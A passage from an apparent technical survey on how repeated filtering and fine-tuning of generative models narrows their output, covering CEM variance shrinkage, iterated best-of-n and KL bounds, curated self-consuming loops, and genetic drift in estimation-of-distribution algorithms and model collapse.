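The usual version in CEM averages the parameters. The new mean is (1 − α) times the old mean plus α times the mean of the kept samples, and the variance follows the same rule. The kept samples always have a smaller variance than the old distribution, so the averaged variance is smaller than the old one. It still shrinks by a constant factor in every round, but more slowly than without averaging.

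With the top quarter, smoothing raises the total distance the mean can travel only from 2.5 starting standard deviations to at most 3.4, even with tiny steps and unlimited rounds. If the algorithm averages standard deviations instead of variances, smoothing does not change the total, because it multiplies each step of the mean and each loss of spread by the same factor α, which cancels out of the sum.

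Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, compare this with a version that averages the data. It mixes the kept samples with the old distribution, in proportions α and 1 − α, and then fits a normal distribution to the mixture. The mixture contains two groups with different means, and the gap between them adds to the variance. In the notation used above, the new variance is

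(1 + α·z·d − α²·d²) · σ²

The new variance is larger than the old whenever α is below z/d, which Ollivier and colleagues call the critical step size. The spread then grows from round to round, and the search can keep climbing for as long as the slope continues. If α is above z/d, the spread shrinks and the search stalls.

| Elite fraction τ | Total distance without smoothing | Greatest distance, averaging mean and variance | Critical step size, mixing the data |
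|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 0.87 |

For example, when the filter keeps the top quarter and α is 0.3, the variance grows by 11% per round. At 0.7, it shrinks by 19% per round and the total distance is 8.8. At 1, there is no smoothing and the distance is back to 2.5. With a stricter filter, α can be larger before the variance starts to shrink, because the kept samples lie further from the old ones and widen the mixture more.

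When the filter keeps more than half the samples, the search stalls at any step size. The threshold then lies below the old mean, so z is negative and the term α·z·d reduces the variance. Because the filter mainly removes the lower tail, the samples it keeps are closer to the old mean, on average, than the original samples were, so mixing them in cannot widen the distribution.

The same limit applies to CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a widely used optimizer that measures the spread of the kept samples around the old mean instead of the new one. Ollivier and colleagues analyze a simplified form in which, at every step size, the variance grows if the share of samples kept is below one half and shrinks if it is above. They report that, in practice, efficient search with normal distributions needs a share well below one half. For a simple bowl-shaped function, the best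 share is about 0.27, or less when the samples outnumber the dimensions.

Other algorithms also have a critical step size. *Black-box optimization using geodesics in statistical manifolds* (Bensadon, 2013) derives one for an update that moves along the shortest path through the space of normal distributions. Above this value, the variance falls to zero exponentially fast and the mean stops moving.

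In filtered fine-tuning, mixing the data would mean training on the kept answers together with unfiltered answers from the old model. Training to convergence on the kept answers alone corresponds to α = 1, where the theory predicts that variance falls fastest.

### What depends on the normal distribution

The finite distance comes from the refit as much as from the filter. After the filter removes everything below the threshold, the surviving samples have a sharp edge on the left and a long tail on the right. A normal distribution is symmetric and cannot keep this shape, so refitting makes the very best samples rarer than they were among the survivors.

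If a model could copy the survivors exactly, selection would compound across rounds as it does for best-of-n. Keeping the top quarter each round would leave the top 1/1,024 of the original distribution after five rounds and about the top millionth after ten.

| Top quarter kept each round | Normal refit | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after 5 rounds | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Distance after 10 rounds | 2.5 | 5.0 |
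| Spread left after 10 rounds | 0.08% | 19% |

With an exact copy, the distance has no upper limit, although each round adds less than the one before. A language model is far more flexible than a normal distribution, but it learns the tail from a limited number of examples, so neither column describes it exactly.

Mixing the data helps for the same reason. A normal curve fitted to both the old samples and the better new ones also puts probability beyond the best of them, so the next round contains better samples than any so far. A model that copied the mixture faithfully would keep more of its old variation, but it would not extrapolate beyond the best samples.

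The total distance also grows with the number of traits. González and colleagues extend their result to a score that is the sum of n independent, normally distributed traits with the same starting spread. With one trait, the total distance is 3.2 starting standard deviations. With 100 traits, their formula gives 35 starting standard deviations for each trait and about 350 of the score's own starting standard deviations for the score as a whole. The score takes about 435 rounds to cover half of that distance, and its gains hardly shrink over the first few rounds.

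This happens because the model treats the numbers as independent. A sample can pass the filter with some high numbers and some low ones, and the next round combines high numbers from different samples. A Gaussian model that learned the correlations among the kept samples would reproduce their combinations of numbers, and its score would again move only 3.2 standard deviations. A language model may fall between these two cases, depending on how freely it combines the good features of different answers.

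A search over bit strings also avoids this stall, given unlimited samples and very small steps. Ollivier and colleagues prove that if the score is a weighted sum of the bits, with positive weights, each bit's probability of being 1 converges to 1, as long as none starts at zero. The variance vanishes only because the search has found the best string. With independent bits, averaging the parameters and mixing the data also give the same result, since each bit has a single probability and no separate variance.

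Ollivier and colleagues also tested a more flexible model on a problem with two equally good solutions. The model was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that can represent dependencies between bits. They compared ordinary gradient steps with natural gradient steps, which measure the size of a change by how much it alters the distribution, not the weights. Over 300 runs, the natural gradient typically kept both solutions, while the ordinary gradient lost one. Developers usually train language models with variants of the ordinary gradient, so small steps alone may not protect variety.

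### The prediction for language models

One part of the theory needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The gain from a round of filtering equals the covariance between an answer's reward and whether the filter keeps it, divided by the elite fraction. For any distribution of rewards with standard deviation σ, it follows that the gain is at most

σ · √((1 − τ) / τ)

When the top quarter of answers is kept, their mean reward exceeds the mean of all answers by at most 1.73σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For normally distributed rewards, the difference is 1.27σ. A model whose answers all earn nearly the same reward therefore has almost nothing to gain from another round, even if much better answers are possible. Here σ must be measured among answers to the same prompt, because selection cannot turn a hard prompt into an easy one.

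If a language model behaves like the normal distribution on a slope, and the top quarter of samples is kept each round, its average reward should rise by about 2.5 points for every point that the standard deviation of its reward falls. On a graph of average reward against standard deviation, successive rounds should lie on a straight line that ends where the standard deviation reaches zero. A model that recombines good features should gain more reward for each point of standard deviation it loses, so the slope of the line would also help distinguish the two cases.

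This prediction applies to graded rewards and a constant elite fraction. With pass/fail rewards, the spread of rewards grows until the success rate reaches 50%, so gains on a hard prompt don't necessarily start shrinking in the first round.

The more distinctive prediction is that the final score depends on the starting model's reward variance. Suppose two models both average 50 points on a prompt, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 5. If both are repeatedly fine-tuned on the top quarter of their answers, the first should stop near 75 and the second near 62.5, even if answers worth 90 exist. Further rounds would not close the gap, because by then neither model has any reward variance left for the filter to act on.

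## Theory: what repeated filtering removes when samples are unlimited

The normal-distribution model stalls partly because a bell curve cannot match the shape of the surviving samples. If a model instead reproduces the distribution of kept answers exactly, and draws enough samples to make random variation negligible, any loss of variety comes from the filter. Filtering then moves probability from low-reward answers to high-reward ones, but it does not change the relative probabilities of answers with the same reward.

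### A pass mark does all its work in one round

Let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and q its success rate on the prompt. Passing answers make up a share q of the samples, so once the failures are gone, each passing answer makes up p₀(y)/q of what remains. An exact fit copies these shares:

p₁(y) = p₀(y) / q if y passes, and 0 if it fails.

Filtering multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, 1/q, so a method that was twice as common as another among passing answers stays twice as common. The new model never fails, so a second round of filtering removes nothing and p₂ equals p₁.

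In the earlier example, methods A, B and C made up 20%, 10% and 10% of draws, and a repeated mistake made up the rest. One round of ideal filtering removes the mistake and leaves the methods at 50%, 25% and 25%, and a hundred more rounds change nothing. Entropy falls from 1.57 bits to 1.50, entirely because the mistake is gone. The trained model in that example had lost methods B and C and kept the mistake, and ideal filtering could not have caused either result.

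A fall in total entropy is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost good answers. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split entropy under pass/fail rewards into three parts:

H = h(q) + q · H₊ + (1 − q) · H₋

Here h(q) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right, H₊ is the entropy among correct answers, and H₋ is the entropy among wrong ones. Suppose a model has two equally likely correct methods (1 bit) and 64 equally likely mistakes (6 bits). If its success rate rises from 40% to 90%, its total entropy drops from 4.97 bits to 1.97, even though the two correct methods remain equally likely. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on mathematics problems with GRPO, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Much of the entropy such a model loses may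 therefore be the variety of its mistakes. Huang and colleagues add that this shift from wrong to correct answers cannot explain the falls in pass@k that other researchers have reported.

### Repeated best-of-n

With graded rewards, convergence takes more than one round. Let F(r) be the share of the model's answers with a reward of at most r. The best of n draws has a reward of at most r only if all n draws do, which happens with probability F(r)ⁿ. If the model learns to reproduce the selected answers, a second round raises F(r)ⁿ to the power n. After t rounds, the share is F(r) to the power nᵗ, the same as after one round of best-of-nᵗ on the original model.

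This determines how much probability each reward level receives. How that probability is divided among answers within a level depends on how the developer breaks ties. If the developer chooses randomly among tied draws, each answer is selected in proportion to its probability, so the ratios between answers stay the same. The table shows two answers, A and B, which share the highest reward and start with probabilities of 1% and 0.5%.

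| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent best-of-n | A | B | All other answers | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.9% | 2.0% | 94.1% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 14% | 7% | 79% | 1.84 |
| 3 | 64 | 41% | 21% | 38% | 3.17 |
| 4 | 256 | 65% | 33% | 2% | 4.55 |

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that this process converges to the starting model restricted to its highest-reward answers, in their original proportions. The result depends on breaking ties at random. Sessa and colleagues allow any fixed order for breaking ties, which is harmless in a single formula but changes the outcome over many rounds. For example, a developer who always keeps the shorter of two tied answers is in effect rewarding brevity, and repeated filtering will remove the longer one.

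The last column gives the greatest possible KL divergence from the starting model, ln n − (n − 1)/n, in nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). For t rounds of best-of-n, this becomes t · ln n − 1 + 1/nᵗ. The total divergence can exceed the sum of the divergences from each round. Each round of best-of-4 moves the model at most 0.64 nats from its predecessor, but three rounds can move it 3.17 nats from the start.

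*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which researchers often quoted as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, so that the same answer rarely appears twice in a batch. For best-of-64, this requires every answer to have a probability far below 1 in 4,096.

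Their derivation assumes that no two answers have the same reward. If ties are broken randomly, the formula still holds as an upper bound when each reward level is counted as a single answer, because filtering doesn't change the relative probabilities of answers within a level. Coarse rewards therefore keep the divergence small. With pass/fail rewards and a 40% success rate, it cannot exceed ln(1/0.4), or 0.92, however large n is. In the table, the true divergence after four rounds is at most 4.18, since no answer's probability has grown by more than a factor of 65.

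*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n on the reverse divergence, that of the starting model from its best-of-n version. For best-of-64 this is 58.8 nats, compared with 3.17 for the divergence of the filtered model from the starting model. The starting model could reasonably have produced any of the filtered model's answers, but many of its own ordinary answers are almost impossible under the filtered model.

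### Noisy choices and the variance of the reward

People who pick answers do not always choose the best one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a filter that allows for this. In its main example, an image generator offers four pictures and the user chooses one to enlarge. The enlarged pictures then enter a public dataset that developers may use to train the next generator.

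In their K-choice model, the generator draws K candidates, and candidate x wins with probability e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r over all K. Between two candidates whose rewards differ by 1, the better one wins 73% of the time. An exact fit to the winners gives

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · Hₜ(x)

where Hₜ(x) is K times the average chance that x wins against K − 1 random rivals. This multiplier lies between 0 and K, so no answer can become more than K times as likely in one round. It depends on x only through the reward. Two equally rewarded answers therefore have the same multiplier, and their ratio never changes.

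Their main lemma concerns u = e^r, a rescaled reward whose greatest value is u\*:

new mean of u ≥ old mean of u + ((K − 1)/K) · Var(u) / u\*

The more the answers differ in reward, the greater the guaranteed gain. Suppose half the answers have u = 1, half have u = 3, and users choose among four. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the lemma guarantees a gain of at least 0.25. The exact gain is 0.39, because the share of better answers rises from 50% to 69%. The gain need not be proportional to the variance, since the lemma gives only a minimum. That minimum applies to u, but the ordinary average reward also rises.

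The variance must eventually vanish because the mean of u can never exceed u\*, so the gains have a finite total, and so do the variances that produce them. The variance also vanishes on the Gaussian slope, but there it can vanish while the mean is still far below the best available reward. Ferbach and colleagues rule this out for the exact loop by showing that the share of answers near the top reward never falls. As long as the mean is clearly below the top, those answers keep the variance above some fixed amount, so the mean must keep rising.

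As with best-of-n, the model converges to the starting distribution restricted to the highest reward level, provided the starting model gives that level positive probability. If the reward varies continuously and only one point reaches the maximum, the distribution keeps narrowing around that point indefinitely.

Convergence can still take many rounds. If only one answer in a million has the top reward, ten rounds of exact best-of-4 raise its probability to 65%, because they are equivalent to taking the best of 4¹⁰ samples, which is just over a million.

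### Rounds as a fading KL penalty

As K grows, the multiplier approaches e^r(x) divided by its average under the current model. After t rounds,

pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x))

This is the optimum under the KL penalty described earlier, with β = 1/t. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the loop reaches it without an explicit penalty or any training on rejected answers. Stopping after three rounds corresponds to β = 1/3, and each further round weakens the implied penalty.

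If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, this rule multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 20 in three rounds and 22,000 in ten. If the difference is 0.1, ten rounds multiply the ratio by only 2.7. Answers with nearly equal rewards can therefore coexist for many rounds, while much weaker answers quickly become rare.

Best-of-n also has an equivalent penalty, but with rank in place of reward. Sessa and colleagues show that it maximizes the logarithm of an answer's rank among the starting model's answers, with β = 1/(n − 1), apart from a small correction for repeated answers. Three rounds of best-of-4 correspond to β = 1/63. Because only rank counts, a difference of 0.001 in reward can matter as much as a difference of 10. Repeated best-of-n will therefore separate answers with nearly equal rewards, whose relative probabilities a noisy choice would barely change.

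### What reference data preserves

Developers can mix the filtered answers with reference data, either from people or from the starting model. Let λ be the number of filtered samples for each reference sample. Ferbach and colleagues then have

pₜ₊₁(x) = (1/(1 + λ)) · p_ref(x) + (λ/(1 + λ)) · pₜ(x) · Hₜ(x)

The first term keeps the probability of every answer at or above 1/(1 + λ) of its reference value. With equal amounts of each (λ = 1), this minimum is half the reference value.

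Ferbach and colleagues prove that, when the loop starts from the reference distribution, the mean of u stays above its starting value. They also bound the concentration. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), meaning that filtered samples make up less than 1/K of the training data, the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds −ln(1 − λ(K − 1)). For choices among four pictures (K = 4), a 20% share of filtered data keeps the divergence below 1.39 nats. A larger share may also be safe, but the theorem does not cover it.

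The protection extends to bad answers. In the example with a 40% success rate, an equal mixture of passing answers and samples from the starting model gives 70% success after one round and stays there, so half of the original mistakes remain. Yang and colleagues study a mixture that multiplies powers of the distributions instead of adding them. It also leaves some probability on lower-reward answers, and it exactly preserves the starting ratios among the best ones.

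### Image experiments with one reward and with several

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The generator, now outdated, was first trained on the 50,000 training images. In each round it produced 50,000 new images, and the K-choice filter kept 2,500 for retraining. A separate classifier with 92% accuracy supplied the rewards.

When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator produced almost only airplanes after ten rounds, as expected, because the other classes had low rewards. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The class proportions still became steadily more uneven, since the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Three separate runs gave similar curves, which suggests that the reward caused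 the imbalance, because chance losses would have favored different classes in different runs.

A third experiment used two real images for every filtered one. The classes stayed nearly balanced, while the average reward rose and then leveled off. The floor in the formula explains the balance. Each class makes up 10% of the real data, so it must keep a share of at least 6.7% if the fit is exact.

Variety also survives if the reward changes from one choice to the next. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, let one reward govern a share w of the choices and another reward govern the rest. If the two rewards have separate regions of near-best answers, the model keeps both regions, and with many candidates per choice their shares approach w and 1 − w. If w is one half and each reward boosts the other's region at most a tenth as strongly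 as its own, the first region ends up with a share between 44% and 56%. Within a region where both rewards are flat, the starting proportions again survive. Averaging the two rewards would not preserve both regions in this way, because an average is a single reward with its own highest level.

A repeat of the CIFAR-10 experiment used rewards for particular classes. Class entropy, which is 2.30 nats for an even spread over ten classes, was 0.03 with one reward, 1.10 with two used equally often and 1.69 with five. An uneven mixture gave much lower entropy than the theory for many candidates suggests. With w at 0.3, entropy was 0.04, whereas a 30:70 split between two classes would give 0.61.

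A small number of candidates is one possible explanation. Suppose there are only two regions, the candidate from the favored region always wins, and each choice is between two candidates. A region with share a, whose reward governs 30% of choices, then moves to

0.3 · (2a − a²) + 0.7 · a² = 0.6a + 0.4a²

This is less than *a* for any share below 1, so the region dies out. With four candidates per choice, its share settles at about 12%, and it approaches 30% only with many candidates. Using several rewards protects a minority preference only if each choice includes enough candidates.

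Falahati and colleagues also ran a text experiment on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with two preferred answer lengths. The further apart the two lengths were, the more varied the model's answer lengths remained. In a simpler simulation with two target points, the model kept both when they were far apart but converged on a compromise between them when they were close.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) also extends the theory to hostile curators, and *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) extends it to several models that train on filtered samples in one loop.

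### Collapse that follows from the objective

Maximizing average reward can collapse a model even if the search samples every possible text evenly and the reward captures human preferences perfectly. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) starts from the fact that a model's average reward is the average of its answers' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Moving probability from any answer to a better one raises that average, so the maximum puts all the probability on the best answer. If several answers tie for the best, any division of all the probability among them reaches the maximum.

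Exact filtering approaches this maximum as the implied penalty fades, while keeping the starting ratios among tied answers. The variety that remains then depends on how many answers tie for the top score. A checker that marks proofs right or wrong may give thousands of them the top score. A reward model returns a score with many decimal places, so usually only one text has the top score. Exact filtering with such a reward model, repeated enough times, leaves one answer per prompt.

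Korbak and colleagues note that a full distribution is useful even for translation and summarization, where they acknowledge that a user may want only the single best answer. The distribution shows how uncertain the model is, they write, and comparing many samples can give a better final answer than taking the most probable one.

Their preferred remedy is the KL penalty, which they interpret as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that the penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse that the objective creates, and so needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. Common outcomes then earn less, and training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Two outcomes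 with rewards of 1 and 2 would end at probabilities of one third and two thirds. Without the division, they would end at 0 and 1.

An ordinary KL penalty also penalizes the removal of wrong answers, even though the developer wants them removed. Huang and colleagues instead penalize only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers. In their GRPO runs, this preserved variety among correct answers and reduced accuracy less than an ordinary penalty of comparable effect.

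Another option is to train the model for how people will use it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a method by Chow and colleagues that scores the answer that best-of-n sampling returns, rather than a single draw. A duplicate answer adds nothing to the n samples, so as n grows, the model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones.

When a model tells only its highest-reward joke, as in the earlier example, the objective causes the collapse, and drawing more samples per round would only make it more certain. In premature convergence, the model settles on a joke with a lower reward. The search has then failed to maximize the objective, and more samples might have prevented this. The filter cannot distinguish the two outcomes, because any model whose answers all have the same reward is a fixed point of the loop. Comparing the surviving answer with the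 best of many samples from the starting model can reveal which outcome occurred.

Losing one of two equally rewarded proofs fits neither description, because dropping it neither raises the average reward nor removes a better solution. The cause must be something the ideal case leaves out, such as a limited number of kept samples, an inexact fit or a non-random tie-break.

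## Theory: how small samples fix traits nobody selected

In the ideal case, two equally good proofs keep their original ratio through any number of filtering rounds. A real filter keeps a finite number of answers, and their mix rarely matches the model's exactly. Training reproduces the mismatch, and the next round samples from the retrained model. Biologists call this kind of random change genetic drift, and it can eliminate a trait that the reward never penalized.

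### One neutral trait

Suppose half of a model's correct proofs of a theorem use induction and half use contradiction, and the reward ignores the method. The developer keeps four correct proofs each round. In the first round, the split is even only 37.5% of the time. Half the time it is three to one, and one time in eight all four proofs use the same method. If the model reproduces the kept mix, the next round starts from there, and nothing pulls the share back towards half. After three rounds, half of all runs have only one method left, and after ten rounds, 93% do.

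Doerr and Zheng (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, analyze the general case for bit strings, using a bit that has no effect on the score. Let p be the trait's current frequency and μ the kept count. Let ρ be the smoothing rate, the fraction of the way that the model moves towards the kept samples (not the elite fraction, for which CEM's notation uses the same letter). If K of the kept samples have the trait, the new frequency is

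p′ = (1 − ρ)·p + ρ·K/μ

Because the filter ignores the trait, K behaves like the number of heads in μ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Its average is μp, so the expected new frequency is p, exactly the old one. The actual frequency scatters around that value with variance

ρ²·p(1 − p)/μ

If a trait's frequency starts at 50%, one round without smoothing (ρ = 1) typically moves it by 25 percentage points when 4 samples are kept, and by 5 points when 100 are kept. With 100 samples kept and ρ = 0.1, it typically moves by half a point.

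### Why the frequency ends at 0 or 1

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. Krejca and Witt describe drift as a general problem of martingales with a limited range, which eventually end up at the limits of that range. Here the random movement stops only at 0 or 1, where p(1 − p) is zero.

Because a method's expected share stays constant, its starting share is also its probability of taking over. If 70% of the proofs use induction at the start, 70% of runs must end with only induction and 30% with none, since any other split would change the average. The average over many runs stays at 70%, even though each run loses one of its methods.

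This takes roughly μ/ρ² rounds. Near p = ½, each round adds a variance of about ρ²/(4μ), so after T rounds the typical distance from the start is ρ√T / (2√μ). That distance reaches ½, enough to take p to either 0 or 1, when T = μ/ρ².

Doerr and Zheng prove that this is the right order of magnitude. To show that drift is no faster, they split each round into μ small steps, one per kept sample, none of which can move the frequency by more than ρ/μ. A standard inequality for martingales with small steps then limits the chance that the frequency strays more than γ from one half within T rounds to

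2·exp(−γ²μ / (2ρ²T))

The proof that drift is no slower uses the square root of the rarer value's frequency. The square root curve flattens as it rises, so equal random moves up and down in the frequency lower the root on average. For example, a frequency of 0.25 has a root of 0.50, while equally likely moves to 0.16 and 0.34 give roots of 0.40 and 0.58, which average 0.49. The expected fall per round is at least a constant times ρ²/μ, so the root reaches the bottom in on the order of μ/ρ² rounds. With smoothing, the frequency never reaches 0 or 1, but it comes so close that from some round onwards every kept sample has the same value.

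### The half-life of variety

If a developer draws two answers from the model, they differ in the trait with probability 2p(1 − p). Doerr and Dufay (2022), in *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*, give an exact law for how this measure of variety shrinks. The expected value of p(1 − p) after a round equals its old value minus the variance of the new frequency, so each round multiplies it by

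1 − ρ²/μ

It halves after ln 2 / −ln(1 − ρ²/μ) rounds, or about 0.69·μ/ρ².

| Kept count μ | Half-life without smoothing | Half-life with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All variety gone after one round | 69 rounds |
| 4 | 2.4 rounds | 277 rounds |
| 100 | 69 rounds | about 6,900 rounds |
| 2,100 | about 1,460 rounds | about 146,000 rounds |

The number of samples drawn does not appear in the formula. Keeping 4 of 8 answers causes the same drift in a neutral trait as keeping 4 of 4,000, although the second filter is far stricter about reward. In *Addressing Sampling Errors and Diversity Loss in UMDA*, Branke, Lode and Shapiro (2007) divide the loss between drawing the samples and choosing which to keep. Drawing N samples multiplies the variety by 1 − 1/N, and choosing accounts for the rest, so drawing more samples only shifts the loss from drawing to choosing. In their simulation, every string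 had the same score and the algorithm kept 10 of 20 strings per round. After about 40 rounds it had converged to practically a single string. The formula predicts that 1.5% of the original variety remains at that point.

With a fixed number of samples, a stricter filter therefore shortens the half-life. A neutral trait has a half-life of 17 rounds when the filter keeps the top quarter of 100 samples, and fewer than seven rounds when it keeps the top tenth.

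Smoothing helps less than it appears to in the table, because it also slows the improvement in reward. At ρ = 0.1, drift per round falls by a factor of 100, but the model needs roughly ten times as many rounds to make the same progress, so drift per unit of progress falls only by a factor of 10. Keeping ten times as many answers per round would give the same reduction with about the same total number of samples.

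A smoothing rate that falls over time can stop drift before it is complete. Doerr and Zheng note that their lower bound extends to CEM with a changing rate if the squares of the rates are summed over the rounds. For example, training on the kept answers from all rounds so far with equal weight amounts to using the rates 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, whose squares have a finite sum. With a kept count of 4, the exact law predicts that 64% of the variety remains on average, however many rounds follow. The rates themselves have no finite sum, so selection can still move a rewarded trait as far as necessary, though more and more slowly.

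### Shapiro's results and the kept count a search needs

In *Scaling of Probability-Based Optimization Algorithms*, Jonathan Shapiro (2002) studied an EDA that learns from only the best string in each round. When all strings score the same, the probabilities stay constant on average, but each run converges to one arbitrary string in about 1/ρ² rounds, which agrees with the later formula at μ = 1. For a search to succeed, selection has to change the probabilities faster than this drift does.

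Shapiro's hardest case is a "needle in a haystack", where one string scores 1 and all others score 0. Until the algorithm draws the needle, it is learning from random strings. He calculates that the learning rate ρ must be below 2^−(L−1) for a string of L bits, or less than one in 500,000 for 20 bits. Drift can also outweigh selection when the score rises smoothly. If the score counts the ones in the string, each bit has only a small influence on which string is best, and ρ must be small compared with 1/√L. For strings of up to 256 bits and rates between 0.1 and 0.4, the average result of his simulated runs was as much as 60% below the optimum.

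A language model's answers are not lists of independent bits, but the result does not require them to be. *Diversity Loss in General Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* (Shapiro, 2006) shows that, when all strings score the same, variety falls by the factor 1 − 1/μ per round in every EDA that learns only from samples of its latest model and fits them by maximum likelihood. The model may include any dependencies between variables.

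Shapiro also points out that this measure can miss a loss of diversity. Suppose a model produces only 010101… and 101010…, equally often. Each position is still 1 in half of the outputs, so the measure shows no loss, even though only two strings remain. For a language model, counting traits one at a time can likewise miss a collapse onto a few fixed combinations of them.

How many samples a search must keep depends on the problem. Krejca and Witt report that, on the bit-counting problem with n bits, drift remains possible up to kept counts of order √n·log n. On the needle problem, the kept count must grow exponentially with n. The LeadingOnes problem, which scores a string by the number of ones before the first zero, falls in between. A bit late in the string doesn't affect the score until every earlier bit is 1, so its probability of being 1 drifts until then. Doerr and Krejca (2020), in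 *A Simplified Run Time Analysis of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm*, prove that a kept count of 128·n·ln n keeps this probability above one quarter for every bit for 2n rounds, with probability at least 1 − 2/n. For 100 bits, that is about 59,000 kept samples per round for 200 rounds. They did not try to make the constant 128 small.

LeadingOnes shows how losing a neutral trait can lead to premature convergence. In fine-tuning, two methods may work equally well on the current training problems, while only one extends to harder problems in a later round. If drift removes that method first, the later reward can't reinforce it. Doerr and Krejca note, however, that an EDA can recover a lost value if it keeps its probabilities away from 0 and 1, though this may take a long time.

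For practical use, Doerr and Zheng recommend choosing a kept count large enough for their bound to rule out serious drift. (Restart schemes are an alternative when no one knows the right size in advance.) For n traits, T rounds and an acceptable failure probability δ, the bound keeps every neutral trait that starts at 50% between 25% and 75% if

μ ≥ 32·ρ²·T·ln(2n/δ)

With 100 traits, three rounds, no smoothing and a 5% risk of failure, the bound requires about 800 kept samples. It is cautious, and a normal approximation suggests roughly 150 would be enough.

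### Traits with a small advantage

Few traits are perfectly neutral. Doerr and Zheng extend their lower bounds to traits that sometimes raise the score and never lower it. Such a trait is no more likely than a neutral one to fall below a given level by chance. This is reassuring only if many samples are kept, because neutral traits fall easily when few are.

Suppose a trait starts at 50% and each round of filtering multiplies its odds by 1.01. Without smoothing, the probability that it eventually takes over is about 1/(1 + e^(−0.01μ)), by a standard approximation from population genetics.

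| Kept count | Chance that the better trait wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 52% |
| 100 | 73% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% |

With ten kept samples, the reward barely affects which trait survives. Drift removes the better of the two traits in nearly half of all runs, which meets the definition of premature convergence. In general, selection outweighs drift when the number of kept samples times the advantage is well above 1, so an advantage of 0.1% requires several thousand kept samples.

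### Traits carried along with rewarded ones

A filter keeps or discards whole answers, so every feature of a kept answer enters the training set, even those that did not affect its reward. Biologists call the equivalent effect in genetics hitchhiking.

Sometimes the starting model already links the two traits. Suppose half of its answers include an arithmetic check, and 90% of these are correct, compared with 30% of the rest. Suppose also that numbered lists appear in 80% of the answers with a check and 20% of those without, but don't affect correctness. Before filtering, half of all answers have lists. Among the correct answers, three quarters include a check, so the share with lists is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. This rise is not drift, because it would occur in every run even with unlimited samples. If a graded reward kept favoring arithmetic checks until every answer had one, the share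 with lists would level off at 80%.

The link can also arise by chance. Suppose only one answer in a hundred solves a hard prompt, and the developer trains the model to reproduce that answer closely. The answer's method becomes standard for that prompt, along with its opening words and variable names. The developer kept the answer because it solved the prompt, but most of its features were accidental, and another run would have found a different answer with other accidental features. For these features, the round amounts to drift with a kept count of 1.

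Branke and colleagues think this interdependence makes the loss from selection harder to remove than the loss from sampling. Refitting their model discards information about which traits occurred together, whereas a language model may reproduce the method and its accidental wording together in later rounds.

### Drift in models retrained on their own output

The clearest tests of drift in text come from work on model collapse, in which models degrade when they train on the output of earlier models. Much of that work uses no reward filter, so sampling is the main cause of the lost diversity.

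*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) derives the same variance formula for a public body of text in which model output replaces a fraction of the words in each generation. The replaced fraction takes the place of ρ, and the number of newly generated words takes the place of μ. Rare forms disappear first, because a form with frequency p is absent from a batch of M words with probability (1 − p)^M. For example, a method that a model uses in 1% of its correct answers is missing from 100 kept answers 37% of the time and from four kept answers 96% of the time. When the method does survive, its share of the kept answers is higher than 1% on average, so its expected frequency does not fall.

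Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, compared the drift formula with measurements from models that predict each word from the previous two. The first model learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin or Melville, and each later model learned from the same amount of its predecessor's output. After 12 generations, 20% of Darwin's rare words and 18% of Melville's remained in the training text. A drift calculation based only on word frequencies, with no adjustable parameter, was within 0.03 of the measurements in every generation. When Le discarded a random half of the output but kept the training text at its usual length, the losses were the same, as expected if only the amount of text kept matters. When each model trained on the text of all earlier generations, including the original, the rare words survived.

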